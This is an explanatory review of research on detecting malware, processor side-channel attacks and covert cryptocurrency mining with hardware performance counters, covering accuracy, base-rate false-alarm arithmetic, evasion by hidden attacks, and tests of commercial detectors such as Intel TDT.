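Five of the six classifiers had a precision of 0%, meaning they correctly flagged no runs. AdaBoost had a precision of 50.85%, so almost half of the runs it flagged were of the clean editor. If the test included equal numbers of runs of each version, that is about as good as guessing. Zhou and colleagues report that the combination evaded detection even when the training data included the editor and the ransomware separately.

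The researchers explain that the ransomware changed the readings only slightly compared with the editor's own activity. A classifier has to tolerate the usual variation between runs, so it can also miss a small malicious addition. The experiment involved only one program, built for the purpose, so it shows that malware can be hidden this way but not how often this would work.

### The semantic gap

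Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to a semantic gap between what a program is for and what the processor counts. In their main example, ransomware encrypts files to extort their owner, while a privacy tool encrypts files to protect them. The two programs differ in who holds the key, which no counter records, but they can use the same encryption functions and cause the same events in the processor.

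They also accuse earlier researchers of confusing correlation with causation, because those researchers did not explain why the events they chose should indicate malware. They apply the same criticism to their own six events. Every program loads and stores data, so they see no reason why counts of loads and stores should reveal malicious intent.

Singh and colleagues wrote several explanations of why rootkits affected particular hardware events, then removed them because their data were not detailed enough to support any. To find the reasons, they would have needed readings at many points within the operating system's code, from both clean and infected runs.

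The encryption argument is correct for programs that do exactly the same work, since no measurement of that work could separate them. But a detector can still be useful if malware merely tends to behave differently from other software. Even Zhou and colleagues' results suggest some such tendency, because their best classifiers did clearly better than flagging everything.

A detector that relies on such a tendency may misclassify software that was missing from its training data. Antivirus products and encryption tools also intercept requests for files, much as some rootkits do. Singh and colleagues turned off all security measures on their test machine, so their clean recordings probably included few programs that behave this way. Their detector had no false positives in the test, but it might well have flagged an antivirus program.

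### Which malware suits counters?

Botacin et al. reply to the sceptics that the answer depends on the type of malware. They find that counters suit malware with architectural side effects, which cause unusual activity in the hardware itself. Attacks on a processor's caches are a clear example. Botacin et al. also find that counters work best in combination with other detectors.

This distinction helps explain the conflicting results. Rootkits that redirect calls add code to common operations, and the counters detected them. The rootkit that directly edited records ran no code during the test, and the ransomware in Notepad++ added only a little ordinary work to a busy program. A single accuracy figure for "malware" therefore depends heavily on the mix of these types in the sample.

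Demme and colleagues had already proposed one way to combine detectors in their patent, *Detection of anomalous program execution using hardware-based micro-architectural data*, which describes using counters as a first-stage filter. When the readings look suspicious, the system runs a slower, more thorough analysis of the program's behaviour. It could also start keeping detailed logs for investigators at that point, since logging every program all the time takes a lot of resources.

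Used as a filter, the random forest from Zhou and colleagues would send about 15% of harmless programs for further analysis, which would save most of the work. It would also miss about 22% of the malware, which the second stage would then never examine. Lowering the threshold would catch more malware but also send more harmless programs for analysis.

The second detector needs to supply information that counters don't. File names and network addresses can help, because they show which data a program uses and where it sends them. *Enhancing IoT Security* combines counters with power readings in a neural-network detector for internet-connected devices, and reports that this can improve on current detection. Power readings may well reduce errors, but they can't solve the encryption problem, because a chip's power use doesn't depend on who holds the key.

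### Later classifiers

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2021 that many researchers had since changed their methods. Some ran their tests on real machines or used proper cross-validation, and others designed custom hardware to replace the standard counters. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues describe one such design by Kuruvila et al., who had found standard counters too coarse to distinguish individual applications. Kuruvila et al.'s counters sort instructions into five types, such as loads, stores and branches, and count how often one type directly follows another. This preserves some information about the order of instructions, which ordinary totals lose.

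Labelling the training data is another problem. A real-time detector has to classify short segments of a run, but researchers usually label every segment of a malware run as malicious, even those in which the malware did nothing unusual. The classifier then learns to treat some ordinary behaviour as a sign of malware, which causes false positives.

*Towards Robust Real-Time Hardware-based Mobile Malware Detection using Multiple Instance Learning Formulation* (2024) labels only whole runs as malicious or harmless. Its method, multiple-instance learning, assumes that a malicious run contains at least one malicious segment and estimates which segments are malicious. With data from 723 harmless and 1,033 malicious samples on a mobile device, this raised precision by 5% without lowering the detection rate. The approach may help detect malware that is active only briefly, if that activity is recognisable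 in the counter readings.

Some recent work avoids the need to recognise malware. The 2026 enclave monitor by Pott and colleagues checks whether a known program has followed a permitted path through its code. This setting is closer to Singh's test program than to the mixed collection of software that Zhou and colleagues used, because the program that should be running is known in advance.

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested 18 types of classifier in 144 configurations and reported much higher scores than Zhou and colleagues obtained. The random forest was the most accurate. Their paper appeared online in August 2026, but they had presented it at a conference in 2024, so its evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

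| Events counted | Random forest | Simple logistic (a linear classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.33% | 79.46% |
| 8 | 97.12% | 77.61% |
| 4 | 95.63% | 76.17% |
| 2 | 89.19% | 71.53% |

The random forest reached 95.63% accuracy with four events, while the best F1 score in the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues was about 85% with six, so the number of events can't explain the difference. The programs and computers also differed. One group ran software in Linux containers, and the other ran Windows programs directly on the hardware.

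How the researchers split their data could also matter. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues do not state that the entries in their training and test sets came from different programs. If several entries came from one program, some test entries would closely resemble training entries. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which had the highest accuracy with 16 events, can exploit such similarities much better than linear classifiers can.

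The authors' explanation is that malware and harmless programs differ in ways a linear boundary cannot capture. Both explanations fit the scores, and testing the same classifiers on programs kept out of training would help distinguish between them. Until someone does that, the 98% figure is weak evidence that counters can detect unfamiliar malware.

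## How many false alarms would a detector raise in everyday use?

Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, but on an ordinary computer almost all programs are harmless. A detector that does fairly well on a balanced sample can therefore raise mostly false alarms in everyday use.

### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analysed this problem for systems that monitor computers for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people overlook how rare the disease is when they estimate this chance, a mistake statisticians call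 the base-rate fallacy.

For a detector, the same calculation gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(bad | alarm) = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the base rate, R is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. The term bR is the share of all programs that are bad and flagged, and (1 − b)F is the share that are harmless and flagged.

Zhou and colleagues reported results close to a detection rate of 83% and a false discovery rate of 20% on a balanced sample. At those rates, a detector tested on 100 malicious and 100 harmless programs would flag 83 of the malicious ones. Those make up 80% of its flags, so it would also flag about 21 of the harmless programs, a false positive rate of about 21%.

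Suppose the detector checks 100,000 programs, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. It flags 83 of the 100 malicious programs and about 20,700 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms are real.

Some researchers report much lower false positive rates. *When Machine Learning Meets Hardware Cybersecurity* (He, Miari and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate. In the same example, it would flag 95 malicious programs and about 2,000 harmless ones, so 4.5% of its alarms would be real. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

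| Share of programs that are malicious | Real alarms (83% detection, 21% false positives) | Real alarms (95% detection, 2% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.05% |

### How solid is the 2% figure?

He et al. ran more than 5,000 programs on a Linux machine and read four counters every 10 milliseconds. They trained their classifiers on seven types of malware and tested them on two others, rootkits and backdoors (programs that give an attacker hidden access), which was a stricter test of detection than most. The best classifier was a random forest improved by boosting, a method in which each classifier in a series is trained to correct the errors of those before it.

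However, they describe holding back types of malware, not types of harmless software. Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the same kind of background traffic. The 2% figure may likewise be too low for harmless programs the detector has never seen.

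Some of He and colleagues' results also seem inconsistent. They report a detection rate of 96%, a false positive rate of 6% and an AUC of 0.82 for a boosted decision tree. But if 96% of malicious samples score above the threshold and 94% of harmless ones score below it, the malicious sample scores higher in at least 90% of malicious–harmless pairs (0.96 × 0.94). The AUC is the share of pairs for which this is true, so it should be at least 0.90. The figures for the best classifier conflict only slightly, and rounding could explain the difference, but the 2% is still best treated as a favourable estimate.

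### What happens when the detector keeps checking?

A false positive rate is measured per unit, such as per program or per reading. Zhou and colleagues measured theirs on one-minute runs. A monitor that runs continuously makes many checks a day, so even a small error rate can produce a lot of false alarms.

Axelsson's main example is a network with a couple of dozen users that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if a detector caught both intrusions every day, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

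A counter-based detector that checks one machine every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day. The table shows the average number of false alarms this would produce, assuming the error rate applies to each check.

| False positive rate per check | False alarms a day, one check every 5 seconds | False alarms a day, one check a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 3,600 | about 300 |
| 2% | about 350 | about 29 |
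| 0.001% (Axelsson's target) | 0.17 | 0.014 |

With a check every five seconds, the detector would need a false positive rate below 0.006% to average no more than one false alarm a day. For an office with 1,000 computers to average one false alarm a day in total, the rate would have to be 1,000 times lower. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that classifies an AI chip's work every few seconds.

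Successive readings are not independent, so false alarms can cluster in ways these averages do not show. A backup program that compresses files for an hour does much the same work throughout. If its readings look like malware at 2:00, they will probably still look like malware at 2:05.

If every reading were independent, a detector with a 2% false positive rate that checked a harmless program every five seconds would almost certainly raise a false alarm within an hour. If a program's readings were instead all alike, the detector would flag 2% of harmless programs at every check and never flag the rest. The average number of alarms is the same in both cases. Real software probably falls between them, so some users would see hundreds of alarms a day and others very few.

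Grouping the alarms by program would let an investigator deal with the backup program once instead of 720 times an hour, though it would not make the detector more accurate.

### Choosing a threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed malware and false alarms by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The detector flags nothing at one end of the curve and everything at the other. Random guessing gives a straight line between these two points, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above that line.

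When malware is rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. In Axelsson's example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Raising the false positive rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 reduces that share to about 17%, even with perfect detection.

Suppose one program in 1,000 is malicious, and a lower threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate by one percentage point. Among 100,000 programs, the detector would then catch one more malicious program and raise 999 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold might be worthwhile if a computer can check each alarm quickly, but probably not if a person has to do it.

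A high detection rate can be misleading on its own. In tests by He and colleagues, one boosted linear classifier caught 99.6% of the malware, the highest rate in their comparison, but also flagged 30% of the harmless samples. Another caught 96% of the malware but flagged 52% of the harmless samples.

### Why accuracy on a balanced sample is not enough

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues started with almost twice as many harmless entries as malicious ones, then switched to equal numbers, which made the test even less like everyday use.

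Their best result was 98.33% accuracy, and they did not report a false positive rate. If this test set was also balanced between malicious and benign programs, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0, if every error was missed malware, to 3.3%, if every error was a false alarm. With one malicious program in 1,000, between about 3% and 100% of alarms would be real. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the figure would be 5.6%.

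They also reported an AUC of 0.999 for this classifier. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless programs. An AUC of 0.999 is possible even if 0.1% of harmless programs score higher than all the malware. Any threshold low enough to catch malware would then flag those programs too. At a base rate of one in 1,000, about half of the alarms would be false even if the detector caught all the malware.

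### How do antivirus products compare?

The German laboratory AV-TEST checks commercial antivirus products against large collections of harmless software. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports its spring results for 14 home products. The laboratory copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications onto each test computer, and 13 of the products flagged at most two. The other product raised 15 false alarms, or about one in 100,000, the rate Axelsson had set as a target. It also blocked two harmless programs in a separate test. A detector with a 2% false positive rate would have flagged 30,000 of the 1.5 million.

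Eight of the products caught every sample in a test with more than 12,000 pieces of malware, so these low rates did not come from setting a very high threshold. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) reports similarly few false alarms for business products. Several of the 16 products wrongly flagged a single file out of nearly 1.5 million, and the others raised no false alarms.

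Other laboratories found more variation. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each, with an average of 14. The test does not give the number of clean files, so false-alarm rates cannot be calculated. The product with 54 false alarms stopped 99.17% of the malware, while the one with two stopped 99.97%. A better detector can therefore improve on both measures, although adjusting any one detector's threshold to catch more malware also tends to raise more false alarms. SE Labs (2026) found that eight home products correctly classified all the legitimate software and websites in its test.

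Antivirus test results are not directly comparable with those of counter-based detectors. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the harmless files come from an archive of known software, and the testers remove doubtful cases such as password-recovery tools and remote-administration software. Such programs are the most likely to confuse a detector. Antivirus products also mostly scan files, which they can look up by identity, while a counter-based detector classifies a program by its behaviour as it runs. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that no collection can include every legitimate file, so a product with two false alarms in the test will have more in everyday use.

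Even so, these differences don't make a 2% rate acceptable, because the gap is more than a thousandfold. AV-Comparatives allows up to 10 false alarms across its whole set of clean files before it lowers a product's rating.

People's patience also limits how many false alarms are acceptable. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. They may then ignore its real warnings too.

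### Using counters as a first filter

Supporters of counter-based detection have a good reply to these figures: an alarm can trigger a slower check instead of going straight to a person, as in the patent by Demme and colleagues.

Suppose the slower check catches 99% of malware and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If it examined all 100,000 programs in the earlier example, it would flag 99 malicious programs and 100 harmless ones. With He and colleagues' detector as a filter, it would examine about 2,100 programs. It would then flag 94 malicious programs and, if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, two harmless ones. The filter would avoid 98% of the slower check's work and almost all its false alarms, but five more malicious programs would go undetected.

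The benefit is smaller if both detectors raise false alarms on the same programs. An encryption tool, for example, might trigger both the counter-based detector and a check for rapid file changes. In the worst case, all 100 false alarms would remain, though the filter would still avoid most of the slower checks. With the weaker detector from the first example, about 20,800 programs would need the slower check, and the filter would miss 17 of the 100 malicious ones.

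Another option is to respond to alarms in a way that does little harm when they are false. The system in *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) uses counters to look for programs that spy on others through side channels. It turns on protective measures for a suspected program instead of stopping it, so a false alarm slows a harmless program down but doesn't make it crash. This works when a suitable protection exists and the slowdown is tolerable.

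### Waiting for several alarms, or adding other evidence

A monitor could also wait for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. If the readings were independent, a 2% false positive rate would fall to 0.0008% (0.02³), or about one false alarm a week with five-second checks. The chance of catching malware would fall from 95% for a single reading to 86% for any given set of three.

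But false alarms tend to come in runs. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the rate for three in a row would still be 1.6% (0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9). Waiting for three in a row would filter out brief disturbances, but not a backup program that looks suspicious for an hour. Tang and colleagues got their best results by combining several samples, but waiting delays the response and misses anything that ends before the third reading, such as the short first stage of the attacks they tested.

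Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising, and commercial antivirus products already do it. In AV-Comparatives' test, products detected an average of 91.2% of the malware when scanning files offline and 96.8% when they could also use their vendors' online services. Running the remaining samples so that the products could watch their behaviour raised protection to 99.79%. The online services can also hold lists of known harmless files, and AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can be more common when a product cannot reach those services.

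A list of approved programs could stop a counter-based monitor from raising repeated false alarms about a familiar backup program. But it would also suppress a real alarm if an attacker took over an approved program, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

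## Do counters work better against processor attacks and hidden cryptocurrency mining?

Attacks on the processor itself should be easier to recognise than ransomware, because they have to disturb the caches, the memory or the branch predictor, and counters record events in those places. Botacin et al. found this type of malware best suited to counters. Hidden cryptocurrency mining also suits counters, because a miner repeats one calculation, which produces steady readings for as long as it runs.

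According to *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023), processor attacks also leave fewer traces outside the counters than ordinary malware does. New hardware defences don't help chips already in use, and software defences can slow a computer down all the time. A reliable detector would let a computer turn the software defences on only during an attack.

### What the attacks do to a processor

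Programs on one computer share its caches, so one program pushes out another's data. In a cache side-channel attack, the attacker times memory accesses to work out which data a victim program has just used, and can sometimes use this information to reconstruct an encryption key. Such attacks usually cause an abnormal number of cache misses.

Rowhammer is an attack on main memory. Reading the same row of memory cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which the attacker may not be allowed to change. The reads must get past the caches, so they also tend to appear as cache misses.

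Spectre makes the branch predictor guess wrong, so that a victim program briefly handles secret data. The processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and the attacker recovers them with a cache side-channel attack. Spectre therefore changes both branch and cache event counts, though not always in the expected direction. On the ARM chip tested in *MaDMAN* (Polychronou, Thevenon and colleagues, 2021), the median misprediction rate was lower during Spectre attacks than in ordinary programs, perhaps because the attacks spend most of their time in short, repetitive loops.

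Cache misses alone are weak evidence of an attack, because any program that works through a lot of data causes them. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) notes that the main loop in Rowhammer and in Flush+Reload, a common cache attack, causes many last-level cache misses while executing only a small piece of code. The thesis therefore adjusts the cache counts by how often the processor looks up the addresses of instructions, which keeps some busy but harmless programs from looking like attacks.

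Some attacks lack even this sign. Flush+Flush times the instruction that removes data from the cache, without ever reloading the data. It causes no cache misses and very few cache references, and according to the thesis, detecting it with the usual counters is infeasible. Prime+Abort also causes fewer cache events than older attacks. Kim, Hahn and Hur (2021), in *Real-Time Detection of Cache Side-Channel Attack Using Non-Cache Hardware Events*, looked for other events that Prime+Abort disturbs and reported a 99.5% success rate with a slowdown of 0.3%. So a detector can sometimes catch such an attack by counting other events, but its designer has to know about the attack first.

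### HexPADS: three fixed rules

HexPADS, which Mathias Payer published in 2016, combines counter readings for each running program with information from the operating system. It is meant to detect Rowhammer and several kinds of cache attack, according to *HexPADS*, a project listing by the Swiss research centre C4DT. C4DT lists the software as inactive.

The detector flags a program when more than 70% of its requests to the last-level cache miss, the misses total more than 100 million, and the page-fault rate is below 0.01%. The last condition presumably separates an attack, which keeps returning to the same memory, from a harmless program that is loading new data.

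Those rules worked on an Intel desktop processor. *Securing IoT/IIoT from Software Attacks Targeting Hardware Vulnerabilities* (Polychronou et al., 2021) tested whether the same signs appeared on an ARM chip used in embedded devices. On that chip, ordinary programs cannot use the instruction that removes data from the cache, so an attacker has to push the data out by loading other data. Many of those extra loads hit the cache. Cache misses fell during both attacks tested, and the cache attack's miss ratio was about the same as that of ordinary programs, so HexPADS's rules would not have worked there.

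HexPADS was also slow. It read the counters once a second and averaged 60 readings for each program, while a Rowhammer attack can flip bits in under 64 milliseconds.

### MaDMAN: a classifier for several attacks

Polychronou and colleagues then built MaDMAN, a detector for all three kinds of attack on the same ARM chip. The chip can count 55 kinds of event, but only six at once, so the researchers compared events proposed in earlier studies with others they chose themselves. The events from earlier studies detected less than 90% of the attacks, and some ordinary programs for embedded devices produced readings similar to those from attacks.

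Their most useful measure was the number of new entries in the TLB, the address-translation table, per access that missed every cache. An ordinary program that misses every cache is often using data for the first time, so it needs a new TLB entry. An attack repeatedly misses on addresses it has just used, whose entries are already in the table. The ratio was therefore much lower during attacks, and its main range of values did not overlap with that of ordinary programs.

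MaDMAN reads its six counters every millisecond and feeds the readings, this ratio and a similar one for instructions to a linear classifier. It averages several readings and several decisions before raising an alarm. With very little averaging, about 7% of harmless cases caused false alarms when several programs were competing for the processor. More averaging cut this to less than 1%, but too much made the detector miss attacks.

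Polychronou and colleagues report 98.96% accuracy and a 0% false positive rate with one program running at a time, and 100% accuracy with up to four programs competing. They chose the amount of averaging that gave a perfect score in the second setting, so the 100% partly reflects that choice. The detector slowed other programs by 1.3%.

The MaDMAN paper also reports that the detector caught every attack modified to look more ordinary, although the paper's conclusion gives 98.3% accuracy for the same kind of test. An earlier detector, which took readings 100 times less often, had fallen below 90% accuracy against a disguised Spectre attack. The evidence for MaDMAN is better than for most detectors.

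The 0% false positive rate is limited evidence because the harmless programs came from two benchmark suites, and the researchers scored whole programs without saying how many they tested. If there were 50, a detector that flags 5% of harmless programs would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them. MaDMAN is also specific to one older ARM design, and its designers had not yet tested it against Flush+Flush.

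### Four gaps in the published tests

Kosasih surveyed 48 papers on using counters to detect cache attacks and graded each paper's testing of its detector. The table shows how many papers got full marks on each criterion.

| What the paper should test | Requirement for full marks | Papers that met it (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No false positives | 6 |
| Slowdown | Detector and test program share the same processor cores | 3 |
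| Speed | Time taken to detect an attack, or how far the attack had got by then | 16 |
| Resistance to evasion | A test against modified attacks | 8 |

None of the papers met all four requirements. Nine did not measure accuracy. Fifteen gave the interval between counter readings but not the time the detector took to recognise an attack, which can be several times longer. More than half did not mention that an attacker might try to avoid detection.

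The accuracy requirement is less convincing than the other three. Kosasih set it because small error rates add up over time, but a researcher who tests five harmless programs is more likely to report zero false positives than one who tests 5,000, so a weak test can earn a better grade.

Kosasih also had trouble obtaining working detectors. Two detectors were available online, and 13 research groups sent their code on request, but only HexPADS and a neural-network detector by Depoix and Altmeyer worked. Kosasih added a third, CacheGuardian-Sentinel, built like many published detectors.

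The main test used 1,000 runs of known attacks (Spectre and Flush+Reload) and 1,000 harmless runs on an Intel laptop processor. A separate test measured how much each detector slowed a file-compression benchmark.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Slowdown, benchmark on one core | Slowdown, benchmark on all cores | Slowdown, benchmark on the detector's core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
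| HexPADS | 86.1% | 0% | none | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 84.3% | 50% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 100% | 0% | 3.4% | 17.2% | 51.7% |

The slowdown figures show how easily a researcher can make a detector's effect on performance look small. If the benchmark uses one core, the operating system can run the detector on another, and the benchmark hardly slows down. Forcing both onto one core overstates the slowdown in everyday use, so the test on all cores is probably the best guide to a busy machine. In that test, the most accurate detector reduced the computer's performance by about a sixth.

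The 1,000 harmless runs in Kosasih's own accuracy test came from only four programs: a stress test, a compiler, an encryption program and a compiler benchmark. CacheGuardian-Sentinel's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how many other harmless programs it would flag.

Reading the counters more often made that detector worse. With a reading every 100 milliseconds it missed nothing, but with one every 10 milliseconds it missed 43% of the attacks. Kosasih's explanation is that a short interval may catch any program at an unusual moment. MaDMAN did well with readings every millisecond, but it averaged several of them, counted different events and ran on a much simpler chip. The best interval evidently depends on the whole design, so researchers can't reuse one detector's interval in another.

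### Attacks hidden inside ordinary programs

Kosasih then hid both attacks inside the compiler benchmark, so that they ran only briefly and occasionally among its normal work. The table compares detection rates for the published attacks and the hidden ones.

| Detector | Spectre, published | Spectre, hidden | Flush+Reload, published | Flush+Reload, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexPADS | 73% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
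| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The last row is misleading because the Depoix and Altmeyer detector also flagged the unmodified benchmark every time. None of the three detectors could tell the benchmark containing an attack from the unmodified one.

Kosasih retrained CacheGuardian-Sentinel with examples of the hidden attacks, but this did not help. It caught all of them but also flagged every clean run of the benchmark, apparently because the readings were too similar for the classifier to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues saw much the same with ransomware inside a text editor, although that ransomware did ordinary work, while Kosasih's hidden programs were attacking the cache and still could not be distinguished from the benchmark.

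Hiding the attack slowed it down. An attacker needed between about six minutes and 18 hours to collect enough data for an encryption key, depending on how thinly the attack was spread, and recovered 436 of the key's 459 bits. CacheGuardian-Sentinel missed even the fastest version. A few extra minutes matter little to someone who wants one valuable key, and even 18 hours may be acceptable.

Kosasih, Feng and colleagues developed this work into a conference paper, *SoK* (2024). They identify the same four problems and conclude that counter-based detection of these attacks is not ready for real-world use. They also report that their hidden attacks caused no statistically significant change in the counter readings, and infer that counter monitoring cannot detect such attacks.

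That last step goes slightly beyond what the experiments show. A different set of events, or readings timed to particular moments in the victim's work, might still reveal a difference. The publisher's page for the 2024 paper lists later work on this problem, including a December 2024 paper, *"There's Always Another Counter"*. But anyone who proposes a new detector now has to show that it works on attacks of this kind, not just on published attack code.

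A study by Jiang and two co-authors, which Kosasih summarises, supports the same conclusion. They attacked programs inside Intel's protected enclaves, extracting only a small part of the secret each time the victim ran. Existing detectors could catch this only with many false positives. The researchers argue that any detector that monitors the victim's performance would have the same problem, because the attack barely changes any single run.

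### Hidden mining

Many cryptocurrencies rely on miners, who compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by repeating one calculation with huge numbers of inputs. Miners earn new coins, but on an ordinary computer the electricity usually costs more than the coins are worth. Criminals avoid this cost by mining on other people's computers, which is known as cryptojacking.

Mining calculations differ between currencies, but each currency has a published algorithm that miners must follow, because the network would reject answers from any other. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* that each algorithm should therefore leave its own pattern in the counters, whichever program runs it.

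The researchers made 50 recordings each of mining 11 currencies with different algorithms and of 11 demanding but harmless tasks, such as video encoding, a Skype call, a computer game and a molecular simulation, on two laptops. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and tracked 28 events, read ten times a second. A few of these events came from the operating system instead of the processor. The researchers summarised each event with 12 statistics, such as its average and variance, and trained a random forest on 90% of the recordings.

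On the remaining 10%, the classifier separated mining from other work with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. It also identified the currency being mined with almost 99% accuracy. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well as 30-second ones.

The laptops had too few counters to record all 28 events at once, so the measuring tool must have rotated the events through them. The resulting estimates are most accurate for steady workloads, and mining is among the steadiest. This probably helps explain why the results are so much better than those for malware in general.

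To test whether the classifier could detect unfamiliar mining software, the researchers trained it on one Bitcoin program and tested it on another. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher. Only about one recording in 22 was of Bitcoin, so the classifier could have missed some of these and still reached that accuracy, but missing all of them would have lowered it to about 95%. The classifier apparently recognised the algorithm and not just the program.

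The researchers ran no such test for harmless software. They split the data by recording, so the training data included all 11 harmless tasks. This matters because mining uses the same kinds of operations as harmless compression and encoding software, according to *DeCrypto Pro*, which describes another mining detector. Gangwal's group included one example of each, and the classifier learned to tell them from mining, but whether it would do so for an unfamiliar encryption or compression program is unknown.

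A profile recorded on one laptop worked on another with the same processor model, but was useless on laptops with a different one. Gangwal and colleagues propose recording the mining algorithms on every processor model, which they consider manageable because chip makers release only a limited number. This is easier than keeping up with all malware, but an outdated collection of profiles would leave new machines unprotected.

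### Why hiding costs a miner more

Gangwal and colleagues accept that miners could evade their detector by slowing down or mixing in other work. They argue that either would reduce calculations per second and therefore profit, and they assume that an attacker wants to earn as much as possible.

The assumption is too simple. A criminal who pays for neither the computer nor the electricity still makes money at half speed, and a miner that runs at half speed for four weeks earns as much as one at full speed for two. If the slower miner goes unnoticed for longer, it may earn more. The researchers mention that some miners already pause while the owner is using the computer.

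Still, a miner loses more by hiding than a cache attacker does. Stealing a key through the cache takes little activity, which the attacker can spread over hours. A miner's income grows with the amount of computing, so anything that slows the computing also reduces the income. A detector that forces miners to run at a tenth of their speed has prevented most of the theft, even if it never raises an alarm. The same would apply to anyone who needs a large amount of hidden computing, including an operator who trains an AI model in secret.

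### Detectors in commercial products

After researchers disclosed Spectre and the related Meltdown attack in January 2018, the security companies Endgame and Trend Micro both published ways of detecting them with counters (Das 2019, slides). The most widely available product, Intel Threat Detection Technology (TDT), is designed to detect cryptocurrency mining and ransomware. It applies machine learning to readings from a processor's performance counters and passes its findings to security software. It can run the machine learning on the graphics processor built into many Intel chips, which leaves the main processor free for other work.

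Microsoft added TDT's mining detector to its Defender security software in 2021, at first in the commercial version, as The Record reported in *Microsoft to leverage Intel CPUs to detect crypto-mining malware*. Intel said at the time that nearly a billion PCs could use TDT, a figure that includes PCs that weren't running it. A ransomware detector followed in 2022. Microsoft has also used TDT since 2018 to speed up ordinary memory scanning for malware, but that feature does not depend on counters.

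Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes how TDT and Defender together detected the malware Mehcrypt. Mehcrypt placed its mining code inside Notepad, the Windows text editor, so there was no suspicious program file to find. Processor use then jumped and stayed high. TDT detected a pattern typical of mining, and Defender had separately detected one program inserting code into another. Based on both signals, Defender blocked the program and raised an alert.

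This arrangement prevents some false alarms, since a video encoder that TDT mistakes for a miner would not normally be running inside Notepad. It also makes TDT's own contribution hard to judge. Microsoft reported detecting miners that misuse legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day, but that figure covers all of Defender's methods.

Intel describes TDT as immune to traditional ways of disguising malware. This claim is plausible for methods that only change how a file looks, because the program still has to do the same work when it runs. But TDT may not detect malware that changes that work, as Kosasih's hidden attacks did.

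### Who has tested Intel's detector?

SE Labs' *Enterprise Advanced Security (Ransomware)* (2023) appears to be the only outside test with published results. Intel paid for it, according to a footnote on Intel's product page. The British testing company attacked laptops with ransomware from nine families, using ten attacks from each, and made two disguised versions of each attack.

| Laptop | Ransomware detected |
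|---|---|
| Intel, TDT with security software | 97% |
| Intel, TDT alone | 93% |
| Intel, TDT with security software installed but inactive | 90% |
| AMD, security software only | 73% |

A 93% detection rate from the processor's readings alone is impressive, especially for ransomware, which was Zhou and colleagues' main example of something counters could not recognise. TDT and the security software each caught some attacks that the other missed, so together they caught more than either did alone.

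Intel says TDT improved detection by 24% over software alone. This matches the 24-percentage-point gap between 97% and 73%, but the 73% comes from AMD laptops. A fairer comparison would have used the same Intel laptops with TDT switched off. The disguises changed how the files looked, and SE Labs does not report any attempt to change how the ransomware behaved on the processor.

None of the setups produced a false positive, but SE Labs' scoring table lists only 25 harmless applications and websites, whereas AV-TEST uses more than a million harmless files. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless item in ten would have about a 7% chance of making no errors on 25 items. SE Labs chose its harmless items partly by popularity and does not say whether they included backup or encryption tools, the programs most likely to resemble ransomware.

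There is fair evidence that TDT detects ordinary ransomware, but almost none about how often it raises false alarms. Its mining detector has been in use longer but has no comparable published test. Neither Intel's product page nor Microsoft's documentation gives a false positive rate for either detector.

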